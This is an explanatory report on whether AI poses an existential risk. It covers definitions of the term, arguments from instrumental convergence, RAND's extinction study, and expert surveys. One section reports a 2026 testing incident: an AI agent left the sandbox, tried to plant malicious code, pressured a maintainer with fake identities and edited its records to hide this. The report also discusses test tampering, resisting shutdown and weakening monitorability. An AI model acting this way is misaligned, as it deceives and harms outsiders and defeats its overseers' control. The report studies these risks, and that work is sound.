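# Is AI an existential risk to humanity, and how does that risk compare with economic and social harm?

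## What makes a risk existential?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and about how much weight that risk deserves compared with the harm AI may do to people's work and relationships. Some hold that the gravest danger is to the human species, either through a sudden catastrophe or through slow damage to relationships, skills and family life. Others reply that such slow damage is serious but recoverable, and that calling it existential confuses priorities.

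The harms compared here have little in common. In the economic case, a firm automates a task and the people who did it lose their jobs. The philosopher Kasirzadeh counts such job losses among AI's social risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the relational case, someone turns to a chatbot for affection and lets friendships lapse. Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI "doomer" narrative is all wrong* classes people's emotional engagement with chatbots as "creeping harm". In the catastrophic case, an AI system evades its overseers, copies itself, resists shutdown and cripples the infrastructure that people depend on. This is one of the scenarios in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

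On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A colleague, Samuel Marks, added in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Marks did not say which outcomes would be similarly bad, but philosophers have been working on roughly that question since 2002.

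### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gave the term its usual meaning, which is a risk that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition came from a grid that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A harm is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, genocide is terminal but local, a fatal car crash is terminal but personal, and a car theft is personal and endurable.

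"Terminal" in this scheme covers more than death. Bostrom counts a lifetime in prison as a terminal outcome for one person, since the prisoner survives but can never lead the life they hoped for. The clause about potential applies the same idea to humanity as a whole.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extended the scope axis to cover time, requiring an existential risk to be "pan-generational", affecting all or almost all future generations. The risk also had to be "crushing" in severity, meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. The paper sorted the possible outcomes into four classes. In the first, humanity goes extinct early. In the second, it stagnates permanently without reaching "technological maturity", which means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the third, it reaches maturity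 in a form with irremediable flaws. In the fourth, it reaches maturity without such flaws but later ruins its prospects.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a shorter version. Existential risks, for Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, are those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Three outcomes fit:

- Extinction leaves a world without people.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves people without civilisation, and with no way of rebuilding it.
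- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation standing but, in Ord's words, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

A catastrophe can be existential whether it happens suddenly or slowly. Bostrom's 2002 paper included a category called "whimpers", in which the things people value disappear gradually but irrevocably. Kasirzadeh later distinguished a decisive pathway to catastrophe, through one abrupt event, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down.

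An outcome also doesn't have to be certain to count as an existential risk. Bostrom gives the first atomic bomb test as the earliest man-made example, because some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. Bostrom still counts the test because he holds that a risk exists whenever people have reason, on the evidence they hold, to assign the bad outcome some probability. "AI is an existential risk" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. People who put the chance at one in ten thousand can accept it along with people who put it at one in two, and most of the disagreement is about how high the probability is.

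### Global catastrophes, and three tests

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide, from which recovery may be possible, so the threshold is far lower than for an existential risk. *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) reports that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in their 2008 book on the subject, set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They left the boundary vague, but a bad influenza pandemic would qualify.

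Such a pandemic would be far from existential. Bostrom observes that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century. Even a very large number of deaths may not be enough. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of that future. A war that killed 99% of people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

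Both philosophers exclude some terrible outcomes on these grounds. Ord excludes "new dark ages". Bostrom's list of endurable risks includes major global recessions, a world war with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade. He adds that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. People on both sides of the AI debate tend to leave this out.

Three tests come out of the definitions, and any harm from AI can go through them:

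1. **Reach.** Does the harm affect all of humanity, or only some people or places?
2. **Severity.** Does it kill people or ruin their lives, or does it leave them worse off in a life still worth having?
3. **Reversibility.** Can people undo it, or can their descendants?

Bostrom folds the third test, permanence, into the other two, since "terminal" and "crushing" both imply it. This report treats it separately because harms are often severe without being permanent, or permanent without being severe. A depression set off by AI might be severe but end after fifteen years. If everyone on Earth forgot how to read a paper map and never relearned it, the loss would be universal and permanent but not severe. A harm has to pass all three tests to count as existential. Genocide fails on reach and the ten-year Reich fails on reversibility, but a similar regime that ruled the whole world and could never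 be removed would pass all three.

Reversibility is usually the hardest test to settle, and the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a harm is permanent. Bostrom concedes that one would expect survivors of a collapse of civilisation to rebuild eventually, and that a plausible account of permanent collapse must therefore explain why they would not. Claims that AI will permanently damage family life or the labour market must likewise explain why the damage would not be reversed.

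Whether a risk is existential does not depend on how likely it is, though its likelihood helps determine how much attention it deserves.

### Three uses of one word

In public debate, people use "existential" in at least three ways. Some mean the end of the species. Others follow Bostrom and Ord and mean the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which includes extinction. A third group means that human life becomes poorer. In an essay in The Conversation, for example, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) argues that reliance on AI will erode people's judgement though the species will survive, and calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". Many people use the word without specifying, as Eisikovits does, which sense they mean.

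Extinction and lost potential overlap a good deal, but *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on how humanity might die out, treats them as related but separate terms. Either could happen without the other. The species could live on for a million years under a tyranny it cannot shake off. It could also vanish without any catastrophe, if *Homo sapiens* slowly changed into descendants who could no longer interbreed with people of today but led excellent lives. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" for this reason. If machines replaced humanity and had lives as rich as human ones, that need not count as an existential catastrophe under his definition, though many readers will feel that it should.

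News reports of AI risk estimates mix these senses. Axios notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI brings disaster, may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for AI killing all humans, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a similar figure, 10% to 25%, for a different event, a "catastrophic outcome". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that "most people could die". The death of most people would not be extinction, but an irreversible loss of control could destroy humanity's potential even with billions still alive.

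An argument can easily slide from one use of "existential" to another. Suppose a campaigner argues that AI companions, the chatbots people use for sustained emotional or romantic contact, wear away the capacity for love. A life without love is hardly a human life, the campaigner says, so AI companions are an existential threat. The campaigner then adds that existential threats must come before all other problems, and concludes that governments should deal with AI companions before pandemics.

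Each step sounds fair enough by itself, but the campaigner changes the meaning of "existential" partway through, from a poorer human life to a lost future. The claim that existential threats come first rests on Parfit's point about the billion years, and the argument doesn't show that chatbots put those years at risk. To repair it, the campaigner would have to show that the loss of love would affect nearly everyone, ruin lives, and be permanent. That might be true, but it is a much larger claim than the original one and needs a different kind of evidence.

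### Could anything be as bad as extinction?

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling societies of interacting agents, criticised Marks's phrase. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) found something "grimly funny" in the phrase and asked what outcomes could be *similarly* bad to human extinction.

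The joke is based on a standard formula from risk analysis, in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, exposure is the value of whatever the event could harm, and vulnerability is how easily the event damages it. For extinction, Benthall takes the exposure to be all human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. Benthall also discusses a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Benthall writes that an AI that dominates humanity rather than killing it is "a different Exposure".

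Benthall's figure for the exposure includes the whole human future, and extinction is only one way to lose that. If an AI system, or a dictator with AI's help, took permanent control and left people in misery, most of the value in that future would be lost too, so the exposure is the same. Bostrom said in 2013 that the failures short of extinction are "of comparable seriousness" for this reason. The philosopher Greaves (2023) lists three examples of such failures in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*: a war or pandemic after which a remnant of humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

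Benthall's incredulity would be better aimed at "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme in which progress levels off somewhat above today's level. People in that world might live comfortably for a billion years. Bostrom classes it with extinction because humanity could have achieved so much more, but a reader who cares more about the people who actually live than about space civilisations that were never built can reasonably refuse to call the two outcomes similar.

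Benthall has other objections that no definition can answer. If an AI system helped somebody design a lethal virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, and Benthall suspects that people would have learned to make it a little later anyway. This is a doubt about whether AI would cause the disaster, not about what counts as an existential disaster.

### Why the concept resists a clean definition

Greaves agrees that defining existential risk as extinction alone is too narrow, but also finds problems with the wider definitions. The most obvious problem is the meaning of "potential". Defining it as the best future still possible wrongly implies that humanity can lose almost all chance of a good future without losing any potential. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. A wonderful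 future is still possible, but nearly all the probability has shifted from good futures to dreadful ones.

Greaves therefore prefers to speak of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability on the evidence. An existential catastrophe is then an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. The yardstick is immediate, painless extinction. In simplified notation, an event C qualifies if

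E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α and that 50% would also be reasonable. The concept is vague, and in Greaves's view its definition should be vague in the same place.

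The event also has to cause the loss, not merely reveal it. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and its subjects find out years later. Their hopes collapse then, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took over.

A definition of existential risk needs to specify that the loss is permanent, because a temporary catastrophe could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves gives the example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which the world returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss could match that of extinction. Greaves excludes such cases because the dangers that worry people in practice are lasting, and acknowledges that this is a choice about where to direct attention.

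Using extinction as the standard of badness is open to dispute. If the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is enormously bad. The implications are less clear on "person-affecting" views, which usually judge outcomes by their effects on particular people, because people who are never born lose nothing. People who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness may not consider extinction very bad either. Greaves points out that even they are likely to want a word for events such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. They would have to judge how bad such an event is by some standard other than extinction.

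The 1% dictatorship also shows that a harm doesn't have to be strictly irreversible to be existential, as long as recovery is unlikely enough. Judging the loss of jobs, skills or friendships by this test therefore means considering how likely people are to win them back, as well as whether they could in principle.

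## How strong is the case that AI could cause human extinction directly?

Extinction may be the hardest existential catastrophe to cause. More than eight billion people live in almost every kind of terrain, and even a disaster that killed nearly all of them would leave survivors. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why an AI system, or a person using one, would do something that kills everyone, and how it could succeed. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked mostly on the motive. The best-known study of the means comes from national security analysts.

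### The argument about motive

The argument starts with developers' efforts to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including science, persuasion, hacking and long-range planning. An effective system could be dangerous without being conscious. Some versions of the argument add that once AI can do AI research, each generation will help build the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could quickly open a gap in capability between machines and people.

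The second step is that the goals of such a system may differ from ours. Engineers train a modern AI model by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than by writing a goal into it, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward. A model rewarded for code that passes tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Getting a system to pursue what its developers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has a method that is guaranteed to solve it. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis". If he is right, developers can't count on a system becoming kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

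The next claim is that a wide range of goals would lead a capable system into conflict with people. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that resources and continued existence, among other things, are useful whatever the goal. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. A far more capable system with a far larger goal would have a reason to take resources that people need and to disable anyone likely to interfere.

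The last step is that people fail to correct the system in time. They might not notice the problem, because the system behaves well whenever it is weak or being watched. They might notice but hesitate, because hospitals and power grids depend on the system by then, or because a competitor would overtake them. Or the system might already have copied itself beyond their reach.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the whole covers the period to 2070:

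0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities: that (1) people can build the relevant kind of system, (2) they have strong incentives to do so, (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, (4) some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways, (5) this escalates into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. The probabilities are his judgements, so the total is no more reliable than they are, but separating them lets a sceptic say exactly which one they think is wrong. Someone who thinks alignment will turn out to be routine engineering can cut the third factor from 0.40 to 0.04, which lowers the original total to half a percent. Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10%.

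Even if every step in the chain holds, the result is human disempowerment, which people could survive. A system that had taken control might kill people because they could still threaten it, or because it wanted the land and energy they use. It might also leave some of them alone. Extinction therefore requires a further step, and estimates that combine the two outcomes don't show how likely that step is.

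I find the step about instrumental convergence the weakest, or at least the most dependent on how engineers build the systems. 

The argument that power is useful for almost any goal assumes a system that pursues some goal consistently over long periods, and a model trained to predict text and complete tasks may have no such goal. The argument also doesn't establish how useful power would be. A robot that fetches coffee gains very little from seizing the power grid. Defenders reply that companies are building agents that pursue objectives for days with little supervision, because customers will pay for them.

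Deliberate misuse requires fewer assumptions than an AI acting on its own, because a person supplies the motive. The usual worry is an engineered pathogen. Few people have the skill to make one, but an AI system that could guide a novice through the work would make it possible for more people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, largely because it lacked competence. However, groups that want to kill everyone, including themselves, are very rare, and a weapon that kills millions is much easier to imagine than one that leaves no survivors.

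### RAND's search for a means

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate manipulation. Vermeer was somewhat sceptical at the outset. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he called pandemics and nuclear war tangible concerns, "more so than AI doom".

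The RAND team concluded that even a nuclear war using all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably not cause human extinction, because people are too numerous and too widely spread for the war, its fallout and the global cooling that followed to kill everyone.

Pathogens worried them more, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considers pandemics a bigger threat than either of the other routes. Yet a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, many of them in isolated places. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to reach those people after the transport that spread the disease had collapsed.

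The team judged that ordinary global warming would leave some regions habitable. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take something like secretly manufacturing enormous quantities of industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

According to the RAND team, an AI system would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is a large obstacle at present because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. An AI system that killed everyone soon would also destroy itself.

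The RAND team did not rule out human extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team found that current AI acting alone was unlikely to cause it, though AI could still do considerable damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The study gives no probability, and it is unavoidably limited because human analysts can assess only plans that humans think of.

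The first of the four requirements is the most disputable. In the argument about motive, people die because the system has another use for the resources they live on, not because it aims at extinction. RAND in effect answers that scattered survivors are hard to kill by accident. That is convincing for a single disaster that ends, but less so for a permanent takeover in which machines keep expanding for centuries. People have driven many species extinct without meaning to, mostly by taking their habitat.

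### What AI agents did in July 2026

Until recently, almost all evidence on AI systems deceiving people came from artificial experiments. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

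UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

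A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff acknowledge that they contributed to the incident. They had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

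One charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code, edited the summary of past work that it relied on, and let it continue. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would do harm. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

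Mythos 5 kept giving bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no equally bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning". One argument was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less, but they also recognised far more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection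 of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's models had also reached the real internet by mistake in four other incidents, during exercises built by another evaluation partner. Anthropic searched a large body of transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found nothing else as severe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that, the same month, OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

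For the argument about motive, the July incident is good evidence about goals. Mythos 5 pursued a task by means nobody wanted, and it did not reliably stop when it knew those means were harmful. It also collected accounts and false identities because they were useful, which is a small case of instrumental convergence. But it was trying to finish an exercise, and the investigators found no sign of a larger goal. Against RAND's four requirements, it had no objective of killing anyone, no control of dangerous physical systems and no way to survive alone, and its attempt at deception failed.

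### Oversight and pace

The last step of the argument depends on whether people can catch a dangerous system in time. A common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning and block whatever looks harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties of models that make this possible and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". UK AISI's December summary of the work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that alignment remains unsolved, which makes oversight more important. Weaker monitoring would make almost any AI accident worse. It also raises the chance that people miss a catastrophic plan, but it is not evidence that any model has one.

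The first step, capability, depends partly on how fast AI improves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers.

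METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would be moving at twice its old pace with AI's help and about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

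Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and expects that it will probably kill everyone if it comes that soon. METR's work gives the timeline some support. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The prediction that everyone would die also depends on the argument about AI's motives, which evidence about pace doesn't address. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning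 threshold.

### The dispute of September 2026

Public argument about extinction had intensified two months before METR reported, when Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In a post, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

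*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Coxon was repeating a warning others had already given. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, as should preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which made it easier for people with very different views to sign.

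His colleagues' replies were more unusual. Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, found this more shocking than the resignation. His essay *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023, wrongly, that OpenAI was months away from runaway self-improvement. The essay's title turns Hubinger's forecast into an accusation, which is fair to make against anyone who believes the figure and keeps building AI. But the accusation concerns Anthropic's conduct, and the figure could be right however Anthropic behaves.

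The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, has long objected to treating superintelligence as the main danger. His 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* argued that unreliable, mediocre AI could do serious harm if widely used. He also thinks debating whether everyone will die can distract people from systems that are already going wrong. The July incident gives him some support, since Mythos 5 was not superintelligent.

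Coxon's warning is hard to explain as marketing, though many people suspect that talk of extinction is meant to make AI products seem powerful. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Fortune (2026) credited him for this but criticised his post as less useful than it might have been, with a call to action aimed mainly at other AI researchers.

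Employees can be sincere about the risk and still be wrong. They see unreleased models and internal results, so their alarm deserves more weight than an outsider's. But nobody at an AI laboratory has observed a superintelligent system either, and people who already fear extinction are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Hubinger is well placed to judge the risk and his 10% is a considered estimate, but it can't be checked the way an attack rate can.

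### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have given the most developed alternative to this picture. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from getting firms and governments to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Adoption is slowest where errors can kill people.

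They also argue that an extremely intelligent system can still have little power to change the world, because people decide what it may access. Engineers have ordinary tools for limiting that power, such as monitoring, fail-safes and the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They argue that a company would not put an AI system in charge of anything important until the system had proved reliable in less important work. They therefore consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and recommend building resilience to many kinds of accident and attack over trying to prevent one hypothetical disaster.

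The events of 2026 count both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AISI's testers gave agents open access to the internet before anyone had shown that the agents would use it responsibly, and later admitted that they had not revisited that decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. If a government institute that specialises in AI safety can make this mistake, a hurried company can too. But ordinary defences stopped the attack. A maintainer read the code and rejected it, and someone else who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. The institute has since introduced tighter network controls and live monitoring, which are the kind of measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

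METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI companies can adopt a new model for their own research long before a hospital or a bank would. If AI speeds up its own development inside a few firms, slow adoption elsewhere would not slow the growth in capability. It would still limit what the resulting systems could do to the physical world, at least until someone connected them to it. Much of the disagreement about extinction is over whether those limits would hold against a system actively looking for ways around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that they would than the July incident seems to justify.

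### Expert probabilities

Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, so reviews such as ÓhÉigeartaigh's collect expert judgements where they exist. The best-known figures come from Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about 15% of those contacted replied.

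The team asked different groups of researchers three versions of the question. Those asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Those asked about the same outcome within 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. Those asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. Loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen, so the third group's estimates should have been lower than the first's. The higher figures suggest that many respondents had no settled number in mind. The means exceed the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

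These answers are out of date, as they were given when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. They also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower than the total, but respondents were not asked how much lower.

In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the risk of extinction alone, which the organisers defined as the human population falling below 5,000. Ezra Karger and colleagues report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but their estimates hardly changed.

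Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts may disagree partly because some are less familiar with the arguments. In its small survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or perhaps only people who are already worried study them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

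## Can many smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also bring down civilisation through smaller harms that accumulate, such as deepfakes, spyware, hacking and unemployment, which people already worry about for other reasons. This could happen without a system powerful enough to take over, and without any single disaster large enough to destroy civilisation alone. By contrast, a takeover by a misaligned system or a pandemic engineered with AI's help would be abrupt and have one main cause. If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched still has a reason to take existential risk from AI seriously.

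### Decisive and accumulative pathways

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may permanently alter the climate. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt events caused by a superintelligent system.

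Researchers usually treat social and existential risks separately. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides how social harms could start an existential catastrophe, and she wants researchers to study the two together.

Her main example of the decisive view is Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". His concept still covers slow-moving disasters, as Michael Aird points out in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020). For example, Ord's central worry about climate change is that people alive now could commit their descendants to a later disaster, rather than that it will end humanity this century.

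The accumulative pathway also ends with a decisive event, a trigger that tips society into unrecoverable collapse. The disagreement is mostly about where to look for causes. Ord's definition focuses on the event that destroys humanity's potential, while Kasirzadeh asks how society became so fragile that an event it would once have survived could destroy it.

Other researchers have adopted her vocabulary, though not always her meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment, concentration of power and enfeeblement, among others, as "accumulative" risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a chain of events in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "accumulative" for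 harm that develops through repeated everyday use. In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted, and each time gets a sympathetic answer that slightly confirms the suspicion. They don't assume that such harms are as severe as existential threats. Their argument could be right even if Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is wrong, because hers requires society to collapse and never recover.

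### How a small failure could spread

Kasirzadeh bases her account of the mechanism on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The mechanism starts with a disturbance, possibly a minor one, such as a bug in one AI model or an error in data that several models learn from. The disturbance then spreads through connections, as when one mistaken order on a stock exchange sets off automatic responses from other firms' trading programs.

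Feedback can amplify the damage as it spreads. Errors grow when each system builds on the previous one's mistakes, and some effects return to their source and worsen the original problem. In her political example, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions. Finally the system reaches a threshold where a small extra push changes its state abruptly. She compares this to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

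On the accumulative pathway, many disturbances of this kind occur at once in the economy, politics and the military. Each affects a different cluster of institutions, but the damage overlaps, and society gradually loses the ability to correct itself. On the decisive pathway, a superintelligence would be a single source of disruption, affecting almost everything and removing obstacles as it went.

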